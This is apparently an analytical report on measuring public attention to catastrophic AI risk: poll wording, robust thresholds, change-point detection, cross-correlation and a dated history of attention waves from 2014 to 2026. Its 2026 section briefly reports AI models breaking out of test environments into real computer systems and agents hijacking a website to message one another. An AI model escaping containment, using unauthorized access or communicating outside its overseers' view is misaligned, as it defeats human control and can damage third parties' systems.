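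Even people who give strong answers about AI risk seem to rarely name technology as a top problem in Gallup's poll. Its September figure for technology was 1%, which could be at most 1.5% before rounding. If all of those respondents were among the 17% who told Politico's pollsters that destruction was almost certain, they would make up no more than about one in 11 of that group. This is only a rough limit because it compares two different surveys and Gallup started interviewing before Coxon's post, but it fits The Argument's finding that few voters who expect extinction rank AI among their top two issues.

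### Lists that include AI

Polls that offer a list of issues fall between the open question and the prompted one. The list reminds people that AI is an option, but they still have to choose it over other issues.

In June 2026, The Argument found that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, while under 0.5% of Gallup's respondents named technology, a ratio of at least twelve to one. Gallup's respondents gave about 1.4 answers each instead of two, but adjusting for that still leaves a ratio of at least eight to one. The main reason for the remaining gap is probably that polls about people's top two issues normally give them a list, though The Argument also surveyed registered voters rather than all adults. An analyst who compared Gallup's June figure with a list-based poll from September could easily mistake the effect of the list for a surge in attention.

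An issue's rank also depends on how finely the pollster divides the other issues. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that AI ranked 22nd among voters' most important issues in September, and that the pollster David Shor described it as roughly tied with crime. Gallup's September figures were similar, at 1% each for crime and technology. Splitting "the economy" into inflation, wages, taxes and jobs could push AI down three places without anyone caring less about it. The share of people who choose AI is easier to interpret, as long as the list stays the same.

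Other lists ask people to rate each item separately, so they don't have to choose among the items. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth and limits on environmental harm as highly important. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) covers a Pew Research Center list on which people can likewise call any number of problems "very big".

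Some groups also give higher ratings to nearly every issue. In Gallup's October survey of voters, Saad found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. If Democrats rate AI higher in such a poll, the analyst should check whether AI also ranks higher among Democrats' issues than among Republicans' before concluding that Democrats care more about it.

Long-running questions about AI in general are a poor substitute, because the answers can stay flat while attention to catastrophe changes. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was again 52% in June 2026. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey from that spring, 54% of Americans felt "cautious" about advances in AI, compared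 with 53% in late 2024. Over roughly the same years, the share of the Observatory's participants who named AI as an extinction risk more than doubled.

Pollsters can also ask about attention itself. In summer 2026, 78% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. That share is already so high that the question could barely register a surge, and the question doesn't distinguish hearing about extinction risk from hearing about chatbots or homework. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) used a more promising format that August, asking, "How closely do you pay attention to information about each of the following topics?" It randomized the order of the topics and reversed the answer options for half the sample so that neither order would favor any topic. A monthly survey that used this format and included "the risk that AI could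 cause human extinction" as a topic would measure attention to catastrophic risk more directly than any of the polls above.

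## Dating the start, peak and end of a wave

Most polls are too infrequent to show in which week a wave of attention began, but searches, news counts and pageviews usually can. Two people looking at the same chart may still disagree about where the rise starts, so an analyst should fix the rules before seeing the data. The following procedure works for any indicator with frequent readings:

1. **Choose the time unit.** Days suit sudden events, and weeks suit series that dip every weekend. Months are usually too long. In newspaper coverage from 2006, a typical surge lasted ten days, as Stefan Geiß found in a chapter of *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* (Vasterman, 2018).
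2. **Estimate the baseline.** Take the median of a quiet period before the wave. One odd week barely moves a median.
3. **Set a threshold.** Find how far each baseline value lies from the median, then take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the data follow a bell curve. The threshold is the baseline plus three of these scaled deviations: *B* + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.
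4. **Find the onset and the peak.** The onset is the first period above the threshold, as long as the next period is above it too. The peak is the highest value.
5. **Measure the fall.** Half height is halfway between the baseline *B* and the peak *P*, or *B* + (*P* − *B*) / 2. Count the periods from the peak until the series drops below it.
6. **Find the end and the new level.** The end is the first period back at or below the threshold, if the next one is too. The median of the periods after that is the level at which the series settles. If a series levels off above the threshold, the wave ends when it first comes within three scaled deviations of its new median.

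### A news series and a search series

Both series in this table are invented. The news row gives the number of articles about catastrophic AI risk per 10,000 articles, and the search row is an index like the one in Google Trends.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 19 | 42 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
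| Search | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 35 | 100 | 22 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

For news, the median of the first six weeks is 5. Three of those weeks are exactly 5 and the other three differ from it by 1, so the MAD is 0.5 and the threshold is 5 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.5, or about 7.2. The wave starts in week 7 and peaks in week 8. Half height is 5 + 37 / 2 = 23.5, and coverage drops below that in week 10, two weeks after the peak. The wave ends in week 13.

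The start of the wave is much more certain than its end. The start would stay in week 7 even with a threshold 18 scaled deviations above the baseline. But lowering the threshold from three deviations to two, or about 6.5, would extend the wave until at least week 14. It is also unclear whether coverage will stay above its old level of 5, because it averages 6.5 over only the last two weeks, which is too short a period to tell.

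The more familiar rule, the mean plus three standard deviations, would miss this wave if applied to all 14 weeks. The mean is 12.3 and the standard deviation is 11.4, so the threshold is 46.5, which is above the peak. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, explain that an extreme value inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. In a set of ten values, no value, however large, can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

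Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a median-based score instead, with a cutoff equivalent to 3.5 scaled deviations. In their simulations of random data without real outliers, the cutoff that gave false alarms 10% of the time was 3.41 for ten values and 3.22 for forty. A threshold of three deviations based on only six quiet weeks will therefore produce some false alarms, which is why the onset rule requires two high weeks in a row. A baseline of six months or a year would be better.

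Geiß's chapter in Vasterman instead dates a surge from when coverage rises above its average for the year to when it falls below that average. To count, the surge must also pass a threshold of at least three times the typical day-to-day change and add at least five articles. This rule, applied to the invented news series with weeks in place of days, gives the same onset but an end in week 11, because the wave raises the average to 12.3. Over a full year, one wave would raise the average much less.

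A threshold can't show what caused a rise. *Reap the Wild Wind* (2024), a study of media storms, used software to find unusual periods in the news and then had an expert review the candidates. An analyst of AI risk should similarly read some of the articles from week 7 before calling the rise a wave of attention to catastrophe. The study also argues that identifying hype requires a baseline of long-term trends and cycles.

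### When the deviation is zero

The same procedure fails for the search series. Four of the six baseline weeks have the value 2, so the median is 2, the MAD is zero and the threshold is also 2. Oracle's *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)* warns that if more than half of the values are identical, the method treats any other value as an outlier. Here it would put the onset in week 6, when the index was 3, and the end in week 14.

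The cause is rounding to whole numbers, which can shift a value by up to half a unit. A simple fix is to set a minimum MAD of 0.5. The threshold becomes 2 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.5, or about 4.2, which puts the onset in week 7 and the end in week 11. The 4 in week 11 could have been anything from 3.5 to 4.5 before rounding, so the wave might have ended in week 12.

It is better to recover the lost detail where possible, for example by downloading the quiet weeks in a window that ends before the peak. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* put overlapping downloads on one scale and averaged 244 of them for each day. This gives decimals instead of whole numbers, but covering two years took 974 downloads.

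With the simple repair, the two series compare as follows:

| | News | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 2 |
| Threshold | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Onset | Week 7 | Week 7 |
| Peak | Week 8 | Week 8 |
| Half height | 23.5 | 51 |
| First week below half height | Week 10 | Week 9 |
| End | Week 13 | Week 11 |

Searches and news coverage peak in the same week, but searches fall faster. By week 10, news coverage is still at 35% of its peak height above the baseline, while searches are at 6%. Real series could differ in this way if people look up a subject once while journalists keep writing follow-up stories.

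The heights of the peaks are harder to compare than their dates. News peaks at 8.4 times its baseline and searches at 50 times theirs, but the search baseline is rounded to 2. It could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, which puts the true multiple between 40 and 67.

### Change-point detection

Change-point detection looks for the moments when a series moves to a new level, without needing a quiet period chosen in advance. The simplest version divides the series into segments, gives each segment its own mean, and picks the division that minimizes

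sum of (value − segment mean)² + *β* × number of changes

The penalty *β* is necessary because extra segments always fit at least as well. Without it, the method tends to find too many changes, as *Change Point Detection by Cross-Entropy Maximization* (2020) explains. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) adds that a penalty that is too small picks up noise, while one that is too large finds only the biggest changes or none at all. The invented news series shows how much depends on this choice:

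| Penalty *β* | Changes found | Weeks in which a new level starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| 100 | 3 | 7, 8, 10 |
| 300 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| 700 | 0 | None |

With a penalty of 300, the wave seems to start in week 8, although coverage had already nearly quadrupled in week 7. Week 7's value of 19 is far from both the quiet weeks and the peak, but grouping it with the quiet weeks adds slightly less squared error (172, compared with 193 for grouping it with the peak).

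The dates also depend on the search method. Some faster programs add one change at a time without revising earlier ones. With the same penalty of 300, such a program would find changes in weeks 7 and 10, which fit the data slightly worse but give a more sensible onset in this case.

Change-point detection is most useful for long series whose level shifts and then remains stable, such as news coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. It suits short waves less well because it represents a gradual decline as a series of abrupt steps. An analyst who uses it should report whether the dates change when the penalty is changed.

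### Does one series lead another?

Cross-correlation measures how closely two series match after one is shifted in time. For a lag of *k* weeks, it is the ordinary correlation between one series in week *t* and the other in week *t* + *k*. If searches usually rose a week after news coverage, the correlation should be highest between each week's news and the next week's searches.

| Comparison of the invented series | Correlation |
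|---|---|
| News with the next week's searches | 0.27 |
| News with the same week's searches | 0.89 |
| Searches with the next week's news | 0.71 |

The match is best with no lag, as expected from two series that start and peak together. But 0.71 is much higher than 0.27 because news fades more slowly than searches, so the search peak in week 8 lines up with news coverage that is still high in week 9. An analyst might wrongly conclude from this difference that searches tend to lead the news. A slow decline can look like a late start in a cross-correlation, which is a good reason to compare onset dates first.

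The fourteen weeks contain only one wave. The correlations come almost entirely from a few high values, and the order could be different in a second wave.

Shared trends cause a more common error. Suppose one series runs 10, 13, 14, 17, 18, 21 over six months and another runs 20, 21, 24, 25, 28, 29. Their correlation is 0.96 because both are rising. But their monthly changes, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, have a correlation of −1 because each series grows quickly when the other grows slowly.

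Many series about AI rose between 2022 and 2026, so almost any two of them will correlate, as will either one with an unrelated series that rose over the same years, such as a product's sales. Comparing changes from one period to the next, or subtracting each series' trend, removes most of this effect. Granger tests, which check whether one series' past values help predict another, need the same precaution.

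### Averaging indicators into one index

A single index of attention is easy to report, but it hides the choices used to build it. If an analyst rescales both invented series to peak at 100 and averages them, the index falls below half height in week 9, when news coverage was still above half height. If news gets three-quarters of the weight, the date moves to week 10. The analyst has to choose the weights, because the data can't determine which are right.

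An average can also cancel out movements in its components. An index that averaged YouGov's figures for concern with the Existential Risk Observatory's figures for awareness would have shown a mild decline in attention between 2023 and 2024, hiding the fact that the two had diverged. An index can also count the same event twice, since a front-page story adds to the news count and then to the searches it prompts. If one source drops out partway through, the index can jump even though none of the remaining series has changed.

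Statistical weighting doesn't solve these problems. Rafe and Das used principal component analysis to combine their 20 search terms into one index, the weighted sum that captures as much of the terms' variation as possible. It captured 58.8%. A second component, which captured another 13.1%, separated the later surge in searches about generative AI and governance from earlier patterns. Governance is the part of their list closest to AI risk, so using only the main index to study risk would lose some of the most relevant information.

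It is usually better to chart the indicators separately, one above the other on the same time axis, than to combine them into an index. An analyst who needs an index should publish its parts and weights, and check whether the conclusion holds when each part is left out in turn.

### Time zones and late data

Even the date of a single post can be uncertain. Accounts of Jacob Coxon's resignation post give either September 8 or September 9, 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026), an Associated Press story from Wednesday, September 9, says that Coxon posted on Tuesday (September 8). The later date could come from confusing the post with the news coverage of it, or from using a time zone farther east. At 8 p.m. in New York in September, the next day begins in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

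Anyone with the web address of an X post can work out when it was created, because X includes the time in the post's ID number. Dividing the ID by 4,194,304, dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, in UTC.

A one-day error matters when an analyst wants to know which of two daily series moved first. Suppose a post appears at 8:30 p.m. in New York, and within the hour people search for it and American news sites report it. A Google Trends chart in UTC would place the searches on the next day, while a database that keeps the publishers' local dates would place the articles on the same day as the post. News would seem to lead searches by a day, although both reacted within the same hour. Weekly data have a similar problem with Sunday events, because some series start the week on Sunday and others end it then.

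Data that arrive late mostly distort the end of a wave. If a database receives 70% of a day's stories on the day itself and the rest over the next three days, its count for the latest day will be 30% too low, and steady coverage will look as if it has begun to fall. Analysts should leave out the most recent days or download them again a week later. They should also chart polls by interview date, because the results can be published weeks after the interviews.

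### Why monthly surveys can't settle the order

If news coverage jumps on September 8 and searches jump on September 9, a monthly poll can't show which of them public opinion followed. The August poll was taken before both jumps, the October poll was taken after both, and the September poll combines people interviewed before and after them.

In principle, the size of September's increase could help date the change. If interviews are spread evenly over September 1–15 and the share of people naming AI as the country's top problem rises overnight from 1% to 6% on September 8, eight of the 15 days have the higher share and the poll averages 3.7%. If the rise comes on September 9, the average is 3.3%. That difference of about a third of a point is well within the margin of error, which is about 1.5 points for a share that small in a poll of Gallup's size. The calculation also requires knowing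 the size of the rise, which is normally what the poll is meant to find out.

Splitting the poll by interview date doesn't help much. 1,200 interviews over 15 days is 80 a day, so about one person a day would name AI before the jump and about five after it. Those numbers could show that opinion changed around the second week of September, but not on which day. To separate September 8 from September 9, a pollster would have had to interview thousands of people a day, starting before anyone knew that Coxon was about to resign.

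## What the data show about each wave since 2014

Dating a wave of attention requires daily or weekly data, and hardly anyone has published such data for catastrophic AI risk. The available data are mostly yearly news totals, polls taken months apart, and view counts for a few famous posts. They leave little doubt that attention has grown since 2022, but they rarely show which month it rose and almost never show when it fell.

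The usual list of waves is also biased, because commentators name each wave after a warning that came just before it and tend to forget the warnings that no wave followed. By Lichtenberg's count, Jacob Coxon's resignation was at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023, and some of the earlier ones came from far better-known people. The events below are therefore labels for periods, and nobody has shown that they caused the waves.

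### 2014–15: Bostrom, Musk and Hawking

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" that October, and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter about keeping AI beneficial.

Only news counts provide much information about this wave. In the press archive that CSET searched, the "Killer Robots" category reached its largest share of AI coverage in 2015, about when one would expect a peak. But that category combined human extinction with autonomous weapons, and in July 2015 the institute released a second letter, which Musk and Hawking also signed, calling for a ban on such weapons. Yearly totals can't separate the reactions to the two letters, so coverage of extinction alone could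 have peaked in late 2014.

Fast and Horvitz's study of the *New York Times* is also consistent with a rise in these years. But its main comparison is with the 1980s, so it can't be used to date a wave that lasted a year or two.

The published evidence shows a wave of newspaper coverage in 2014–15 but almost nothing about whether the public noticed. The current Wikipedia series starts in July 2015, after all of these events except the weapons letter. YouGov first showed Britons its list of extinction threats in 2016, when 5% picked AI, and there is no earlier figure to compare that with. Google's search data go back far enough, but a chart that also includes 2026 may round the whole period down to zero.

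### 2016–22: a shrinking share of a growing subject

*Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) says that existential risk from AI made occasional headlines before 2026 but never became a lasting public concern as climate change and nuclear war did. Figures from 2019 to 2022 mostly support this. In a small sample of tweets about AI from spring 2019, 5% concerned existential risk. Vicsek and colleagues found only a few mentions of it in 208 newspaper articles from 2021 and 2022. When the Existential Risk Observatory first asked Americans to name possible causes of human extinction, in December 2022, 7% named AI.

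Journalists kept covering the subject, however. The number of articles in CSET's category stayed above the nine-year average in 2020, but the category's share of AI articles fell to 0.2% because other AI coverage was growing much faster.

Part of the gap between 5% of tweets and 0.2% of articles comes from how the researchers counted, rather than from Twitter users caring more than editors did. CSET's search missed roughly half of the relevant articles, and press releases made up 43% of its AI material. If both figures hold for this category in 2020, correcting for them raises the article share to about 0.7%. The tweet share could be as low as 2%, but even that is nearly three times as high. The remaining gap could be real, since people who tweeted about AI in 2019 were probably more interested in speculation about its future than the average business reporter was.

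Politicians' attention seems to have been low as well. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a critical account by a group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that US government documents from around 2016 and European Commission documents from around 2021 never list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of that May's extinction statement in a speech. The contrast is a little less sharp than this suggests, because the White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* did discuss superintelligent machines that escape human control, though it concluded that the possibility should have little effect on current policy.

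### Spring 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the risks, and on May 30 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction.

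News coverage of AI had already surged by then. Ryazanov and colleagues found 6.4 times as many AI articles a month in the half-year after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, as in the half-year before, and articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence rose from 15 to 100. Because their data run to the end of May 2023, these figures combine the effect of ChatGPT with any effect of the pause letter and Hinton's warnings. The data end just as the extinction statement came out.

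The April surveys, by contrast, came too early to capture any reaction to Hinton's departure or the extinction statement. YouGov measured concern at 46% on April 3, and the Observatory found that 12% named AI unprompted, up from 7% in December. YouGov didn't repeat its question until late November, when the figure was 43%, and the Observatory didn't repeat its own until the following April. Concern could have risen to 60% in June and fallen back by autumn without either series showing it.

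In Britain, about 17% of respondents picked AI from YouGov's list of extinction threats in 2023, more than three times the share in 2016. This confirms that concern rose, but the comparison spans seven years, so it gives little evidence of when.

News and survey data both show that attention was higher in spring 2023 than in late 2022, but they can't confirm that it peaked in May or June, when most people who followed the subject would place the peak. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* judges the extinction statement to be the most successful attempt so far to get public and media attention, yet finds little strong evidence that such warnings made the public more interested in AI regulation. Both findings may be right, because a person can be struck by a headline about extinction without looking up AI regulation.

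### 2024: concern falls, attention goes unmeasured

By 2024 many people thought the subject had gone away. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that AI's "godfathers" once toured the world warning of extinction, but that people then used AI for work, school and birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world.

Prompted concern in YouGov's surveys fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, a drop too large to be explained by sampling error. The share who named AI unprompted rose from 12% to 15% in the year to April 2024. With 300 people in each survey, the real change could have been between a fall of 2.5 points and a rise of 8.5, so awareness held roughly steady or grew.

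Nobody seems to have measured how much people talked about extinction in 2024. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues covers January 2022 to October 2024, but its main figure for existential risk, 7.2% of articles that reported harm from AI, combines the periods of rising and supposedly declining attention. On X, Jan Leike's May 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI eventually drew 6.1 million views, but without similar posts from 2023 for comparison, that number doesn't show whether the audience had shrunk.

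*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* also appeared in March 2026. People may well have been talking about it less than in 2023, but they had not forgotten it. In December 2025, 24% of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, more than three times the share in 2022.

### 2025: a wave that is easier to name than to find

Accounts of public attention to AI risk in 2025 usually cite two events. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September, and on October 22 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it.

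YouGov's surveys put the start of the rise earlier than either. Concern that AI would end the human race grew between March and June 2025, at least three months before the book came out.

An unexplained jump in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" makes the search data hard to interpret for much of the summer. At least one observer at the time attributed about 70% of a record peak in "AI risk" searches to alarm over Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, after it praised Hitler in July. But the index had jumped on June 5, a month before Grok's posts, and it stayed high until August 1. There may have been a reaction to Grok during those 58 days, but the record alone is not evidence of one.

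There are polls from the autumn but no before-and-after comparison. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News. In it, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. The nine-point difference suggests that this belief had grown, but the 2023 survey also asked about eight other threats, including an alien invasion, and asking about them may have changed how people answered.

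Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025, about two weeks after the book's release and two and a half weeks before the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute published the results as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). A second survey with the same questions in November would have shown whether opinion changed after the statement, but none appears to exist.

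The Observatory measured 24% in December, 20 months after its previous reading, so the nine-point rise could have come with the book or the statement, in the spring, or in late 2024. Across the surveys, awareness, concern and belief were all higher at the end of 2025 than in 2024. Nothing published shows a peak or a decline, so it is hard to call 2025 a wave rather than part of a longer rise.

### January to August 2026: jobs, data centers and escaped agents

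In February 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay mainly about jobs that drew 55 million views on X in a day. The same month, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views in two days. Two posts are a tiny sample, and luck plays a large part in what spreads, but the difference is consistent with Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which says that until September the backlash against AI centered on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers.

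Opinion polls from the spring also concern AI in general. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively, making it less popular than the immigration agency ICE. Lichtenberg reports that three separate trackers found opinion on data centers shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March. These results are not evidence of a wave of attention to extinction, because they include anger about electricity.

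The summer's events were more directly related to catastrophic risk. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. One of OpenAI's targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development. On September 4, news broke that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

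Awareness rose over the same months. In August, 34% of participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey named AI unprompted, up ten points from the previous survey in December. The Observatory attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" of heavy media attention, though it presents this as a personal impression. Shumer's essay and the fight over data centers also fell between the two surveys and may have contributed. The Observatory also suggests that awareness was growing about as fast as it had after ChatGPT's launch. Awareness rose five points in the four months to April 2023 and ten points in the eight months to August 2026, which is 1.25 points a month in both periods, although the exact match is partly luck given the sampling error.

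Voters' priorities barely changed. *Six-Chart Sunday* (Mehlman, 2026) cites a July Pew Research Center survey in which fewer than 4% of voters named AI as their top issue, and fewer than 4% named data centers. Gallup's figure for technology was between zero and 1% all year.

### September 2026: the largest surge, and the first two weeks

Coxon posted at 8:04 p.m. New York time on Tuesday, September 8, according to the timestamp in the post's ID number. That was 12:04 a.m. on September 9 in Coordinated Universal Time, which probably explains why some accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), give the later date. Evan Hubinger followed 83 minutes later with a message of support, in which he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%.

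News coverage began at the same time because Coxon had given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting, as Lambert (2026) points out in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about AI, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. The post, the newspaper story and the podcast are therefore not three independent signs of rising interest, and their order doesn't show whether social media led the press.

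The evidence on news volume is all examples and impressions. PBS News Hour opened its broadcast with the subject on September 9. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) covered it at length in *TIME* six days later. Kahn wrote that the warnings had dominated the global news cycle for a week, but Kahn edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage and would see more AI news than most people do. Mehlman's "1,000 op-eds" is a figure of speech and can't be used as a count.

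Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote on September 15 that public attention to AI risk "has surged", and included a chart of its salience. The chart can cover only the first week of the wave, so it can't show how long the surge lasted. It needs a baseline of months or years to show how unusual the surge was.

Some indicators would have detected the start late or missed it. The Senate was in recess until September 14, so a count of mentions in its floor debates would have put the onset almost a week late, even though Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the post. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, classifies the resignation as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred. A count of incidents that excluded hazards would include the summer's escaped agents but show nothing for the week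 when the most people were talking about extinction.

The surge also involved several events. On Friday, September 11, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the company favored a coordinated industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Musk endorsed its call for slower research. The following week President Trump called the campaign against AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy", as Hashim and colleagues reported. A daily news series would probably show several overlapping peaks, so the half-height rule would measure how often new stories arrived as much as how quickly people lost interest.

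#### Why this warning spread

Writers offered several explanations that week, and the data don't show which is right. Lichtenberg stresses the data-center backlash, which had already turned people against the industry. Kahn puts more weight on the summer's incidents and on people's own experience with AI agents. Lambert also mentions the incidents and striking AI advances, such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and adds that fear is an easy story to follow.

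Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so repetition alone can make it spread. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence about the danger itself.

Shumer's essay counts against the data-center explanation because it reached 55 million views in February, just as opinion on data centers was starting to turn. A very large audience for alarming posts about AI therefore already existed. The change by September seems to be that a post about extinction could reach that audience, and the escaped agents are a more obvious reason for that than electricity bills. This is a guess, since it rests on one case from each period.

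#### How fast attention fell

View counts are the only published figures that show a decline. Coxon's post gained 5 to 7 million views an hour during its first night and roughly 200,000 an hour by the weekend, a fall of more than 95% in five days. Interest in the subject must have fallen more slowly than interest in the post, because by the weekend people could read about Altman and Amodei instead.

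No search, article or television count that runs from September through November appears to have been published, so nobody can say from such data where attention settled. One very small series does span the period. The archive of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* shows how many readers liked each issue:

| Issues | Likes per issue |
|---|---|
| June 17 to July 21 | 33, 28, 30 |
| August 4 to September 15 | 42, 51, 56, 45 |
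| September 29 to November 24 | 26, 30, 32, 16, 26 |

The rise in August and the fall after mid-September are both larger than chance would explain, although newer issues have had less time to collect likes. The September 1 issue, published a week before Coxon resigned, had the highest figure. Its lead over the September 15 issue is small enough to be noise, but readers had clearly reacted to the escaped agents by August. They subscribe to an AI safety newsletter, so their reactions are a poor guide to anyone else's. Likes also don't measure alarm. Still, the series shows that a specialist audience's attention can peak before the public wave begins.

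On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a statement about the company's risk-taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement has over 1,000 signatories. This is evidence of what campaigners did, but it doesn't show how many people noticed.

#### What the September polls add

Polls from the weeks after the resignation found widespread worry. In Politico's poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half said it would be good to slow AI development, and nearly three in four said technology companies weren't doing enough to prevent harm. In another poll, cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60% of voters thought AI executives were telling the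 truth about real dangers, although many commentators had dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing.

These data don't isolate the effect of September's events. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the same week as a series of warnings, but the rise it reports could have happened at any time since the previous survey, and "the impact of AI" covers much more than catastrophe. People are most likely to misuse the Observatory's 34% figure. It comes from August, so it can't show any effect from Coxon, and no later survey with the same open question appears to have been published. Gallup also began its September interviews before the post.

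The indicators therefore all show the surge beginning on the night of September 8, if only because reporters and X users were reacting to the same announcement. The view count is the only measure of the peak, and no indicator measures the general public's level of attention afterward.

### The waves side by side

In this table, "missing" means that nobody appears to have published a usable figure on catastrophic AI risk for the period.

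| Period | News | Google searches | Social media | Wikipedia | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Highest share of AI articles in 2015, but includes weapons | Missing | Loss of control a growing share of AI posts on Reddit | Missing | Missing |
| 2016–22 | Share down to 0.2% in 2020; count above average | Missing | 5% of AI tweets in 2019 | Missing | 7% name AI unprompted (December 2022) |
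| Spring 2023 | Articles on general AI up from 15 to 100 in half a year | Missing | Missing | Missing | 12% unprompted; 46% concerned |
| 2024 | Missing | Missing | 6.1 million views for Leike's post | Missing | 15% unprompted; 36% concerned |
| 2025 | Missing | Missing; "AI risk" and "AI safety" distorted June 5 to August 1 | Missing | Missing | 24% unprompted; 53% think destruction likely |
| January–August 2026 | Missing | Missing | About 1 million views for Sharma's post | Missing | 34% unprompted |
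| September–November 2026 | Missing | Missing | 169 million views for Coxon's post by September 13 | Missing | 63% see at least a moderate risk; 1% name technology as top problem |

Of the 35 cells, 21 have no figure. The two empty columns are Google searches and Wikipedia, the two sources that anyone can download for free. Scattered charts of Google Trends data exist, but none appears to show all these waves on one scale.

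### Do the disagreements come from the public or the instruments?

Views of a post drop sharply within days, while the share of people who think of AI when asked about extinction has risen with every survey since 2022. Both measurements can be accurate, because people who look something up once may remember it for years.

The figures from 2023 and 2024 allow a rough test of this. If nobody new had become aware after April 2023 and 5% of aware people had forgotten each month, the share would have dropped from 12% to 6.5% in a year. That is a larger fall than the Observatory's April 2024 reading allows. Either people forget the idea slowly, by no more than about 2% a month, or new people kept learning about it after the headlines faded. The weak part of the comparison is the "brief search peak" that people usually describe, which has hardly any published search data behind it.

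The Observatory's series could still overstate the national rise in awareness if awareness, like concern, grew faster among liberals. Americans who take studies on Prolific tend to lean liberal, and YouGov found that concern about extinction rose 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but hardly at all among conservatives.

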